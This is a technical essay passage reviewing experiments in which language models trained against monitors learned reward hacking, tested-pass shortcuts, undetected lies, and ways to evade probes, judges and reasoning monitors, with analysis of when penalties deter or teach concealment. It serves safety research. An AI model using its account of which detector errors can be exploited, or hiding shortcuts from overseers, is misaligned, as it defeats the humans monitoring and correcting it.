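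KL regularization ties the policy to its starting point throughout training. Cundy and Gleave write the quantity to maximize as

$$R(y,x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\bigr)$$

where $\pi_0$ is a fixed reference model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A standard result gives the policy that maximizes the average of this quantity:

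$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y,x)/\beta}$$

The final odds of a hidden deletion against a careful attempt equal the reference model's odds times $e^{\Delta R/\beta}$, where $\Delta R$ is the hidden deletion's score minus the careful attempt's. Suppose the hidden deletion scores 2 points more, and the reference model produces one for every million careful attempts.

| $\beta$ | Hidden deletions per careful attempt in the optimal policy |
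|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.145 | about 1 |
| 0.1 | nearly 500 |

The change is abrupt, and it depends only weakly on how rare hiding was at the start. If the reference model hid its overreach a thousand times less often, the value of $\beta$ at which the odds are even would drop only from 0.145 to about 0.097. Wong and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, at which the optimal policy would hide almost always. At that level the reference model still affects which behaviors appear early, but it doesn't prevent the policy from eventually adopting one that scores better. (The formula applies to raw scores. GRPO's division changes their scale from group to group, so these values of $\beta$ don't carry over to it directly.)

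Cundy and Gleave concluded that KL regularization helped keep some of their models honest. Their default coefficient was 0.1. They doubt that developers of the largest models can rely on this protection, because training for reasoning models uses ever smaller coefficients.

The protection also requires a reference model that is already careful, because strong regularization preserves whatever that model did before. Suppose the reference model overreaches in 90% of attempts, detection is random, and overreach loses 1 point on average. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy still overreaches in about 55% of attempts. Without the KL term, the same penalty would eliminate overreach.

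### Frequent and severe punishment in people

People also seem to learn less from rare, severe penalties than the average penalty would suggest. Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, ran four experiments with 816 students and online participants. Participants could repeatedly earn extra money by reporting a false result. At first, nobody checked. The experimenters then announced that they would verify a random sample of answers and fine each false one they found. One group faced frequent checks with small fines and another faced rare checks with large fines, but the expected fine was the same for both.

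Frequent checks with small fines reduced cheating more than rarer checks with large fines. The advantage was larger among participants who had cheated more before the checks began. It was also larger when checks were rarer overall, and it disappeared when they were moderately common. It persisted when the experimenters announced the size of the fine in advance, which should have helped the policy with large fines. *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021), an account of the research from the American Technion Society, which supports the lead author's university, reports that when enforcement started below 10%, raising it by a few percentage points cut violations drastically.

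The researchers propose that people decide by recalling a few similar occasions, which usually include no rare events. Someone who recalls five past violations, each with a 1.5% chance of a fine, has a 93% chance of recalling no fine. If each had a 30% chance of a fine, that would fall to 17%. Offenders' limited experience of punishment could also explain the judges' view that certainty deters more than severity, without Becker's inference that offenders like risk.

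How much weight people give a rare loss depends on how they learn about the risk. When experimenters describe a gamble and ask for a single choice, people tend to overweight rare losses. In one study that *Humans as intuitive classifiers* cites, 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, though the average loss is the same. By contrast, in the studies of repeated choices that *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reviews, people who learn from experience consistently act as if they underweight events with less than a 20% chance. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* reports that when an action is rarely punished, neither experience nor information reliably teaches people what causes the punishment, even if it is severe.

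Data on drivers support the same conclusion. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2020) used speed-camera records of more than a million cars to compare drivers on either side of two speed thresholds, one for getting a ticket and one for a higher fine. After a ticket, the share of trips above the speed limit fell from 30% to 20%, and the chance of another ticket fell by 70%. Raising the fine from $40 to $85 had little further effect. Because the records come from cameras, they can't show whether drivers also slowed down on roads without cameras.

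A trained policy is closer to the participants who learned from experience than to those who read a description, because only the penalties it actually receives change its parameters. But it doesn't decide by recalling five past attempts. In the basic policy-gradient update, a rare penalty of 200 points counts in full whenever it occurs, so rarity adds noise, which more training can average out. GRPO's division comes closer to the human error, because it gives rare, severe penalties too little weight even over unlimited attempts. The case for frequent, moderate penalties is therefore strongest for a developer who uses GRPO with small groups and keeps the division.

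## Experiments comparing detectors with random errors and detectors with patterned errors

As argued earlier, a penalty can teach restraint if the detector's mistakes are random, but may teach concealment if they follow a pattern the policy can learn. A direct test requires training the same model against both kinds of detector, and Wong and colleagues came closest to this. They penalized reward hacking instead of overreach, but the argument applies to any unwanted behavior that raises the score.

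### A coding task with a loophole

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing a set of tests and half a point for compiling. A flaw in the task let the model replace the tests with its own, so it could get full marks for a wrong answer.

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of answers before training. After 200 steps of training without a monitor, it cheated in about 79%. The later study ran each setup ten times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the problems, and all ten unmonitored runs ended in cheating. A run counted as cheating if cheating answers came to outnumber correct ones or if nearly all answers came to fail.

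The monitored runs subtracted 3 points from every flagged answer. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by computing the true verdict from the original tests and flipping it at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. Nothing in an answer showed whether its verdict would be flipped. They compared these monitors with two realistic ones, a probe and a judge. The probe was a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. They trained it on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. The judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, which scored each answer for signs of cheating using a general description that didn't mention the loophole.

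Most runs with the probe or the judge still ended in cheating. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat them at both suppressing cheating and improving the model's programming, even though the 70% monitor started out less accurate than either the probe or the judge.

### The accuracy at which cheating stops paying

When cheating began to spread, the model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly. An honest attempt therefore averaged $0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 = 1.55$ points before any penalty, while cheating earned 3.5, so the benefit of cheating was $b = 1.95$. A simulated monitor with accuracy $a$ flags a share $a$ of cheating answers and $1-a$ of honest ones. The earlier condition for restraint with false alarms, $(p - p_0)F > b$, becomes

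$$(2a - 1) \times 3 > 1.95$$

which holds when the accuracy is above 82.5%.

At 90% accuracy, cheating averages $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$ points, and an honest attempt averages $1.55 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$. Wong and colleagues give the same figures. However, they describe the false alarms as affecting only correct attempts, which would leave honest attempts at about 1.45 points and lower the break-even accuracy to 74%. The 1.25 figure follows only if honest failures are penalized too. At 70% accuracy, cheating averages 1.4 points and an honest attempt 0.65, so training should favor cheating. At 50%, the monitor flags honest and cheating answers equally often, so no penalty would deter cheating.

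The threshold depends on how good the model is at the task. If it solves a share $s$ of problems, cheating earns $3(1-s)$ points more than honest work, and the break-even accuracy is $1 - s/2$. At the start of training $s$ was 20%, so the threshold was 90%, and even the best simulated monitor had no margin. It gained one only as the model got better at programming. (These are average scores. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can shift the thresholds somewhat.)

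One of the three runs with a 90% monitor in *Steering RL Training* failed in a way that fits this. After about 50 steps, the monitor missed a few cheating answers, which earned full marks. By about step 100, cheating made up a fifth of all answers and averaged 0.8 points, less than honest attempts overall but more than the 0.5 points for an honest failure. On a problem the model can't solve, a penalty of 3 only cancels the 3 points that cheating earns, so a detected cheat scores the same as an honest failure. An undetected cheat scores more, so cheating has the higher expected score at any monitor accuracy below 100%. As with the folders and archives, the break-even test applies separately to each context, and the model may be able to recognize problems that are too hard for it as one such context.

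The study suggests a penalty of 4 points for this situation, which would lower the average score for cheating to −0.1. Honest failures would still score higher, at 0.1 points, even with a 10% false alarm rate. But a larger penalty also takes more points from correct answers that the monitor flags by mistake, and the 2025 study found that less accurate monitors left the model worse at programming.

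Making the problems easier lowers $b$ instead. Wong and colleagues built an easier training set on which the model started with a 49% solve rate. This would lower the break-even accuracy from 90% to about 75%. Easier problems helped even without a monitor, when cheating always scores more than honest work. On the easy set, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in cheating, and it began about 70 steps later on average than on the hard set. One likely reason is that correct answers raise a group's average score, so the first successful cheat gets a smaller advantage. Doubling the length of the runs on the easy set barely changed the results, which suggests that easier problems did more than delay cheating.

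### How much of the difference comes from the pattern

Accuracy can be misleading because a monitor that flags few answers can be accurate and still deter little cheating. The table uses the rates that Wong and colleagues measured for the two real monitors on answers set aside before training. For each monitor, it shows the expected extra penalty for cheating and the solve rate above which the monitor would deter cheating if its errors were random. When the model solves 35% of problems, the extra penalty has to exceed 1.95 points to deter cheating.

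| Monitor | Accuracy | Cheating answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Expected extra penalty | Solve rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 2.40 | 20% |
| Random errors, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.20 | 60% |
| Random errors, 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 10% | 1.24 | 59% |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.91 | 36% |

The probe would have been too weak to deter cheating even if its errors had been random. Its expected penalty was almost the same as the 70% monitor's, so a pattern in its errors isn't needed to explain why the two did about equally well or why the 90% monitor did better. The judge started close to break-even, and its expected penalty was more than one and a half times the 70% monitor's, yet the 70% monitor did at least as well. This is better evidence that patterned errors made the judge less effective.

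Wong and colleagues tried two judges that allow a cleaner comparison. Before training, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 each flagged about 67% of cheating answers and about 4% of honest ones, so by the break-even test they should have worked equally well. But models trained with GLM 5.1 cheated less and ended up solving 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. GLM 5.1's accuracy as a judge also fell less during training. Wong and colleagues say it would take more judges to establish how general this is.

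The drop in judge accuracy during training is the most direct evidence that the policy learned a pattern in the judge's errors. In the first three runs with the Qwen3 235B judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges, not used in training, lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same answers. The policy had apparently found weaknesses that different judges share. The accuracy of a monitor with random errors cannot fall this way, because no change in the answers makes a flipped verdict more likely.

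Wong and colleagues also looked for features of the text that correlated with the judge's mistakes. The judge more often missed cheating answers that included certain kinds of explanation or apparent justification. One kind appeared in 5% of cheating answers in unmonitored runs and in 29% in runs with the judge. Each of these features correlated only very weakly with the judge's errors, so none explains much alone. The correlation was larger for admissions that the code was broken or incomplete, which made the judge more likely to catch the cheating. The penalty did not stop the model from cheating, but it made these admissions less common, from 42% of cheating answers in unmonitored runs to 6% in runs with the judge.

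The results don't all favor random errors. In the 2025 study, a probe trained on examples of this kind of cheating was only 80% accurate during training, but none of its three runs ended in cheating, while one of the three runs with a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate did. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have reacted to precursors of cheating. If so, many of its false alarms would have penalized answers close to cheating, which would help to suppress it. Three runs are too few to settle this, but patterned errors don't necessarily help the policy cheat. They do harm when the policy can use the pattern to keep the forbidden behavior and avoid the penalty.

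### What happens as the penalty gets stronger

Wong and colleagues varied the strength of the monitoring in several ways, including by halving and doubling the usual penalty. If the probe's errors had been random, the expected extra penalty would have been 0.62 points at half the usual penalty, 1.24 at the usual penalty and 2.48 at double. Only the last exceeds the 1.95 points that cheating adds.

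Weak penalties and monitors that flagged little did not reduce cheating. The model learned to cheat despite the occasional penalty, without first learning to evade the monitor. The earlier argument predicts this below the break-even point, where the penalty is too small to deter cheating or to give the policy much reason to hide it.

Stronger monitoring suppressed more cheating but also changed the model in ways that made the probe less reliable. Wong and colleagues measured this change, which they called representation drift, by running the probe on the same text twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's, and taking the difference between the scores. Because the text is identical, a lower score reflects a change in the model's internal activity rather than its answers. In runs with the probe, the model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe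 had always been bad at recognizing. Its internal activity shifted later, after cheating had become common.

The setups were compared by the ratio of the average penalty in the first 20 steps to the rest of the reward. A higher ratio went with less cheating (a correlation of −0.65) and, more weakly, with more drift (a correlation of 0.24 in magnitude), leaving most of the variation in drift unexplained. Some of the drift may not be a response to the monitor, since producing thousands of cheating answers could change how a model represents cheating anyway. But the drift was concentrated at the layer the probe read and one nearby, which suggests that the penalty contributed to it.

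The strongest setup used a double penalty that rose with the probe's score, and 40% of its runs collapsed. In those runs, the model stopped solving the problems and produced useless answers that the probe scored as harmless. By then most answers received some penalty, so avoiding detection by the probe gained more points than solving the problems.

A model can learn to evade a monitor without misbehaving. In one run, Wong and colleagues set the probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60% of answers at first, all of them honest. By the end of training it flagged almost none. The model never cheated, but its internal activity had drifted, and the probe's true positive rate on a fixed set of cheating answers had fallen from 89% to 48%.

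In the earlier model of visibility, the push toward hiding was $F\,o\,\partial p/\partial v$, which vanishes when there is no overreach. False alarms add a second push. If innocent work gets flagged more often when it looks more suspicious, the policy gains by looking less suspicious whatever it does, and the size of that push is

$$F\,\frac{\partial p_0}{\partial v}$$

This term doesn't contain $o$, so it rewards honest changes, such as writing clearer code, as much as changes that blind the detector. The model had been honest throughout that run, so the fall in flags didn't reflect better behavior.

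### Lies that the detector misses

Cundy and Gleave trained models against a lie detector whose mistakes the models could learn. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a true answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The detector was a probe trained on a language model's activations, using 5% of the data.

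The experiment simulated a company with two kinds of human raters. Cheap raters preferred a lie if they didn't know it was one. Expert raters recognized lies, but they reviewed only the answers that the detector flagged. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a true answer 1, and a detected lie −1. False alarms didn't lower the score of a true answer, because an expert would confirm that the answer was true.

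If every lie has the same chance $p$ of being caught, a lie averages

$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

The average score for a lie is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever the chance of detection, $p$, is above one third ($b = 1$ and $F = 3$ in the notation used here). Cundy and Gleave couldn't reliably set the true positive rate below about 50% to 60%, so every detector they tested caught more than a third of lies. If the misses had been random, honest answers would have scored better on average in every run.

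The models trained with GRPO instead became mostly deceptive when the true positive rate was below about 0.7. (Cundy and Gleave put this threshold between 0.6 and 0.75 in different parts of the paper.) Lies rose abruptly to over 85% of answers. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the data | Average score of a lie if misses were random | Answers that were lies after training |
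|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

The policy probably learned which lies the detector misses, which would explain the gap between one third and 0.7. Cundy and Gleave don't compare these two values, but their results support this explanation. Suppose a detector catches 90% of blunt lies and 30% of evasive ones, and evasive lies make up one sixth of the data. Its overall true positive rate is 80%, and the average lie scores −0.4 points. But an evasive lie averages 1.1 points, slightly more than the truth, so a policy that can learn the difference will tell evasive lies. The break-even value of one third applies to the lies the policy learns to tell, not to those in the data the developer used to measure the detector.

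The trained models' lies fit this account. With GRPO, the detector used in training missed nearly all of them. In the second model in the table, almost all answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many were lies that still scored much higher than true answers.

### Other explanations for the gap

The policy never received the scores of 2, 1 and −1 directly, so something else in the training might have raised the threshold. Cundy and Gleave first turned the scores into preferences between the two answers to each question. The probability that the simulated rater chose the lie was

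$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

where $R$ is the score of each answer. This gives about 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one (the paper gives 5% for the latter, which doesn't follow from the formula). If the misses are random, raters prefer the lie in a share $0.73(1-p) + 0.12p$ of cases. That is more than half only when $p$ is below about 0.38. Turning scores into preferences therefore moves the break-even point slightly, from 0.33 to 0.38, which is still far short of 0.7.

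Cundy and Gleave then trained a separate reward model on these preferences to score new answers, and GRPO used those scores. A faulty reward model could have favored lies for reasons unrelated to the detector, so they checked its effect by training a better-informed version directly on the three scores. If the detector had missed lies at random, this version could have learned nothing more about the misses and should have given every lie about the same average score. Instead it made deception more common. The policy became honest only above a true positive rate of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model.

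The better-informed reward model could also tell detected lies from undetected ones. When the detector caught about 60% of lies, the reward model correctly classified about 80% of the detected lies and 70% of the undetected ones. If the misses were random, those two percentages could add up to more than 100% only if the model had memorized examples.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that this explains everything. When the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model identified rose only from about 35% to 55%, while the rate of deceptive answers jumped from about 25% to 90%. But a single kind of lie could plausibly cause such a jump. Training favors honesty until the reward model rates some kind of lie above the 1 point given for the truth, and after that each update can make that lie more common.

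GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which favored overreach in the earlier examples with rare penalties, can't explain the gap either. Here the reward model averages over the detector's verdicts before GRPO receives a score. If the reward model couldn't distinguish the two kinds of lie, it would score all lies similarly and below the truth, and the division wouldn't change that order.

The 0.7 threshold for GRPO depends on the strength of KL regularization, whose coefficient was set to 0.1 in the main experiments. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, around 90% of answers were undetected lies when the coefficient was below 0.05, and deception fell toward zero as the coefficient rose. With a detector that caught about 91%, the coefficient mattered much less. Regularization can't be the source of the deception, since there was more deception when regularization was weaker.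 The starting model wasn't mostly deceptive either. The original Llama model lied in 22% of answers, and the first stage of training, which imitated the preferred answers, didn't make it lie at a substantial rate.

The KL results also suggest that the policy stayed honest for different reasons at different true positive rates. At about 70%, it stayed honest mainly because regularization kept it from moving to the better-scoring lies. At 90%, Cundy and Gleave think the reward model had seen too few undetected lies to learn what they had in common. The main training set had 58,500 pairs, so a detector that catches 95% of lies leaves about 2,900 undetected, compared with about 25,000 for one that catches 57%. Honesty was not the best-scoring behavior in either case, because a policy that told only the lies that the detector missed would still have scored 2 points for telling them.

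Models trained with DPO on the same labels lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic true positive rates. Deception rose gradually as the detector got worse, much like the share of preferred lies in the data. Changing the KL coefficient made no significant difference, and at a true positive rate of about 90%, fewer than 10% of answers were lies whatever the coefficient. DPO seems to have responded mainly to how often lies were caught on average, while GRPO, which explores, found lies that the detector missed. The same detector therefore behaved almost like one with random errors under DPO but was exploitable under GRPO.

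Cundy and Gleave did not run GRPO with a detector that misses lies at random. They compared their method with random checks only in a calculation of labelling costs, so the argument from exploitable errors rests on ruling out the alternatives. Wong and colleagues, by contrast, trained models against random errors directly.

### When flagged answers lose points automatically

In the main experiments, expert review protected true answers from false alarms. Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper version in which flagged answers automatically got −1 point, even if true. This version is closer to the penalties in the coding experiments and to what a developer would probably use in a long training run.

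For detectors that caught between 50% and 90% of lies, the results were similar to those with expert review. But deception increased again between 90% and 100%, where more sensitive detectors also raised more false alarms. To catch more than 99% of lies, the detector had to flag over 10% of true answers. The average scores don't explain the increase, because at exactly 10% a true answer would still average 0.8 points, far above the roughly −1 for a lie. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the false alarms gave the reward model extra information about how the detector works. The results are preliminary, and at 95% one model lied much more than the others. If the effect is real, lowering a detector's threshold to catch more violations can help a policy learn to avoid the detector, as it did in the coding run with no cheating.

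### How far the results reach

Both studies used small models. Wong and colleagues trained only Qwen3-4B, without letting it write out its reasoning before answering, and Cundy and Gleave trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Among the Llama models, size had no clear effect on deception. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected, which would raise the true positive rate needed for honesty. But they found that lie detectors improve slightly with model size, so the net effect for a much larger model is uncertain.

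The researchers also knew what the violation would look like. In the coding task, it was one loophole they had built in, so they could compute the true verdict and then flip it at random. In DolusChat, a lie is an answer that contradicts the facts supplied with the question, and the scoring rule rewards undetected lies by design. All of Cundy and Gleave's results come from DolusChat. They expect the same factors to matter elsewhere, but don't expect the thresholds to be the same.

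Wong and colleagues also tested realistic monitors on two other tasks, medical advice and short biographies. In the biography task, where the model learned to invent facts, a probe detected 68% of violations when tested beforehand but only about 30% of those that appeared as the behavior spread during training. The model may have learned to evade the probe, or its inventions may simply have differed from the examples used to build the probe. In either case, the true positive rate measured beforehand overstated how well the probe would work when the penalty was needed.

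## Which detectors keep working when their score becomes a penalty

The biography probe caught less than half as many violations during training as expected from its earlier test, but other detectors have kept nearly all their accuracy through hundreds of training steps. Much of the difference comes from whether a detector measures a feature of the attempt that can't change unless the overreach stops, or only a sign of overreach that can change while the overreach continues.

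In the tidy-up task, an agent can't destroy the backup and also leave it in the folder, so the missing backup is part of the overreach. A delete command in the shell log or a line about old backups in the agent's notes is only a sign of overreach, because the agent can leave out either and still destroy the file. The pressure to hide overreach is proportional to how much detection depends on signs the agent can hide. A penalty based on the notes therefore creates that pressure, but one based on the missing backup doesn't.

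Each feature reveals only one kind of overreach. For example, comparing the folder before and after would miss an agent that copied the access key out of the backup without changing the file. Many detectors fall between the two extremes, because the agent can change what they read, but only with some effort.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search that text for talk of cheating. Such talk is only a sign of cheating, because a model can take a shortcut without mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).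 The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Much of the drop in hacking-related words would then have come from the model still acknowledging shortcuts, but more briefly. A developer who tracked only those words would have seen a large improvement while cheating increased.

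In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the frequency of these words stayed about the same. This suggests the penalty caused the drop, although the comparison involves only one run of each kind. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

### Five detectors on the same coding task

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors as penalties on one task, which allows a direct comparison between signs and features. The language model Qwen3-8B was trained on programming-contest problems, with up to three tries at each. It scored 1 point for passing visible tests that it couldn't edit. It could cheat by hard-coding (printing the expected outputs instead of computing them) or by adding special branches for the visible inputs. A judge model, GPT-5.4, labeled the passing solutions as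 honest or cheating, but its labels did not affect the training score.

That score was

$$R - \lambda\psi$$

where $R$ is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the detector's score from 0 (innocent) to 1 (suspicious), and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions cheated. The main detector, HackTrace, is a probe that reads the model's activations while it writes the code. With HackTrace as the penalty and a weight of 2 or 10, cheating fell to 1–5% of passing solutions, and honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%.

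The prompt in these runs permitted the shortcuts. It stated that printing the expected outputs counted as success and that a general algorithm wasn't needed, so the model wasn't overreaching by the definition used here. Jiang and colleagues count the shortcuts as violations because the task's designer wanted general solutions. Under a neutral prompt, the model took a shortcut in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. The model also had no reason to hide shortcuts that were permitted, and in one large sample 93% of cheating solutions included a comment naming the shortcut.

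The study uses AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a detector separates cheating from honest work. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen cheating solution higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score honest solutions as more suspicious than cheating ones.

The table compares five detectors at a penalty weight of 10. The cheating shares are for passing solutions to problems kept out of training, and the AUC is for the model's own passing solutions in training.

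| What the detector reads | Cheating, steps 20–120 | Cheating, steps 140–240 | AUC, steps 121–240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the code | 4.7% | 19.8% | 0.14 |
| Literal values | 10.5% | 4.7% | 0.99 |
| Literal values and edits to the tests | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.98 |
| Activations after a question about honesty | 3.9% | 1.1% | 0.91 |
| Activations while writing code (HackTrace) | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.89 |

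The word detector seemed to work for the first 120 steps. Then the model learned to cheat without the telltale comments, and the detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14, which means it rated an honest solution as more suspicious than a cheating one about 86% of the time. Between steps 121 and 240, 344 of the passing solutions in training (46%) cheated, mostly in a few of the runs. The detector scored 339 of them below 0.5. HackTrace, which had no influence on these runs, flagged 96% of them.

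A shortcut still works without a comment, but a program that prints a memorized answer normally has to contain that answer. The literal-value detector measures how many of the visible inputs and expected outputs appear in the code as fixed values. It also uses a few related features, such as whether the program reads its input. On the 344 shortcuts from the word-detector runs, it had an AUC of 0.96.

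The third detector in the table combines these seven features with 15 that describe edits to the tests. The model couldn't edit the tests in these runs, so those 15 never varied, and the combined detector's score depended only on changes in the same seven features. Its better results must come from how it weights them, or from chance. The 95% intervals for steps 140–240 overlap, at 0.3–2.3% for the combined detector and 0.5–12.3% for literal values alone.

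The shortcut does not strictly require even a literal value, because a model could write 6 × 7 instead of 42 and the shortcut would still work. The AUC of 0.98 suggests that such disguises had not become common by step 240.

It is less clear whether detectors that read activations keep working. In the coding experiments with random-error monitors, the policy's internal activity drifted, which made a probe less reliable. HackTrace stayed more reliable, with an AUC of 0.98 over roughly steps 260–360. Over those steps, 0.8% of passing solutions were cheats. One likely reason is that HackTrace was trained on about 133,000 labeled attempts at the same kind of task, while the probe in the earlier experiments was trained on deception in unrelated tasks.

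Where a probe reads the model's activations may matter too. After the model finishes, the fourth detector adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", then reads the activations there. Jiang and colleagues compared the direction that separates cheating from honest work in the original model's activations with the same direction in the trained model. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.95 over the generated code but only 0.61 after the added question.

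A model may need to represent values before it can hard-code them, but its task score doesn't depend on its internal state after the question. If so, activations during writing are closer to being part of the shortcut itself. The comparison is uneven, however, because the first figure averages over hundreds of positions in the text and the second comes from just one.

Training labels also affect what a detector learns to detect. HackTrace's labels include shortcuts that failed. When the model could edit the tests, activation-based detectors trained on all attempted shortcuts recognized attempts with an AUC of 0.96 or higher. Those trained only on successful shortcuts scored between 0.13 and 0.65. They had learned to separate success from failure as well as cheating from honesty, so a penalty based on them would miss many failed attempts to cheat.

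### How large the penalty has to be

At a penalty weight of 1, an average of 30% of passing solutions still involved cheating with HackTrace, and 39% with a version of the honesty-question probe, across evaluations from step 20 to step 120. The average scores at this weight show that the detectors still recognized the shortcuts but the penalty was too small.

| Outcome | Training score with HackTrace | Training score with the honesty-question probe |
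|---|---|---|
| Shortcut that passes the tests | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Honest solution that passes | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Attempt that fails | −0.05 | −0.13 |

A detected shortcut still scores more than a failure, so the model scores higher by cheating on a problem it can't solve honestly. Some training problems in these runs had visible tests with a deliberately wrong expected value, so only a shortcut could pass them. If the detectors' scores stayed the same, the penalty weight would have to exceed about 1.2 with HackTrace, or 1.9 with the other probe, for a passing shortcut to score less than a failure.

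On ordinary problems, if shortcuts always pass, honest work scores higher on average than cheating once the model can honestly solve enough problems. That threshold is about 15% with HackTrace as the penalty and about 43% with the probe. In most of the penalized runs, honest solutions passed in between a fifth and a third of attempts, which is above the HackTrace threshold but below the probe's. This may explain why the results diverged when Jiang and colleagues continued training at a weight of 1. Over steps 260–360, cheating fell to 0% of passing solutions with HackTrace and rose to 51% with the probe.

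These results come from six runs per detector and vary a lot. The evaluation problems all had correct tests, so the results don't show that the model stopped cheating on problems where only a shortcut could pass. Both penalties failed at a weight of 0.5, where the model would have to solve well over half of the problems for honest work to score better under either detector. HackTrace did worse, with 81% cheating compared with 53% for the other detector, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

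A large penalty can instead leave almost no solutions, honest or cheating. With an earlier version of the honesty-question probe, trained on incomplete labels, a penalty weight of 10 took an average of 2 points from each honest passing solution late in the first 120 steps. Passing earned only 1 point, so submitting nothing could score better. The share of attempts with an empty solution file rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360. By then no attempts cheated, but only 2% passed honestly. After retraining on the complete labels, the same type of probe kept honest solutions at 26% of attempts over steps 260–360.

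### What a near-zero monitor score shows

If a monitor detects a sign of a violation, its score can fall to zero whether or not the violation stops. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports both outcomes in the same setup. Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short Python problems, each with one visible test and a few hidden ones. The model could cheat by hard-coding the answer to the visible test. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

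Their monitor measured how early the model settled on its answer. It cut off the written reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and had the model answer immediately, four times at each point. The more often these early answers matched the final one, the higher the score. They reasoned that a model can settle on a hard-coded answer at once, while real problem-solving takes longer.

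Three runs that differed only in their random seed all ended with a median monitor score of 0, but they cheated on 15.6%, 88.3% and 93.8% of attempts. In the worst run, every sampled attempt began with a generic sentence about carefully reading the tests, and 119 of the 120 cheating solutions hard-coded the visible answer. The padding delayed the answer past the points where the monitor checked for it. In a version that used less compute, with a single cut, the monitor's average score was lowest in the run with the most cheating.

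The setup made this kind of evasion easy. The penalty fell only on attempts that settled on an answer earlier than their group's average, so it always pushed the model to settle later. A minimum length for the reasoning also encouraged the model to write padding. Three runs are enough to show that both outcomes can occur, but too few to estimate how often.

Zhou and Tao also trained against a probe whose score was near zero for a different reason. In a test before training, they read the probe at the end of the model's code, and it had an AUC of 0.775. During training, the software read it after an added question about honesty, where its score was about one billionth from the first recorded step onward. A score that hardly varies gives training almost nothing to act on, and the model cheated in at least 95% of attempts in all three runs. Only the hidden tests distinguished the runs with little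 cheating from those with a lot.

### Whether every detector eventually fails

Results like these support the broader claim that any monitor will fail if developers train against it. Zhou and Tao review several studies in which models learned to evade monitors of their reasoning or activations. No detector is perfect, and if some form of cheating escapes detection and scores well, a model trained for long enough will probably learn it.

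HackTrace is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. It held cheating near zero for 360 steps on the task where the word detector failed within 240. Strong KL regularization can't fully explain this, because cheating stayed at 0.3% of passing solutions in continued runs with a KL coefficient of only 0.0001, the coefficient Zhou and Tao used. The penalty also cut cheating in a larger model, Qwen3-14B, from 96% of passing solutions to 4%. But those runs lasted only 120 steps, and the word detector had also looked successful at that point.

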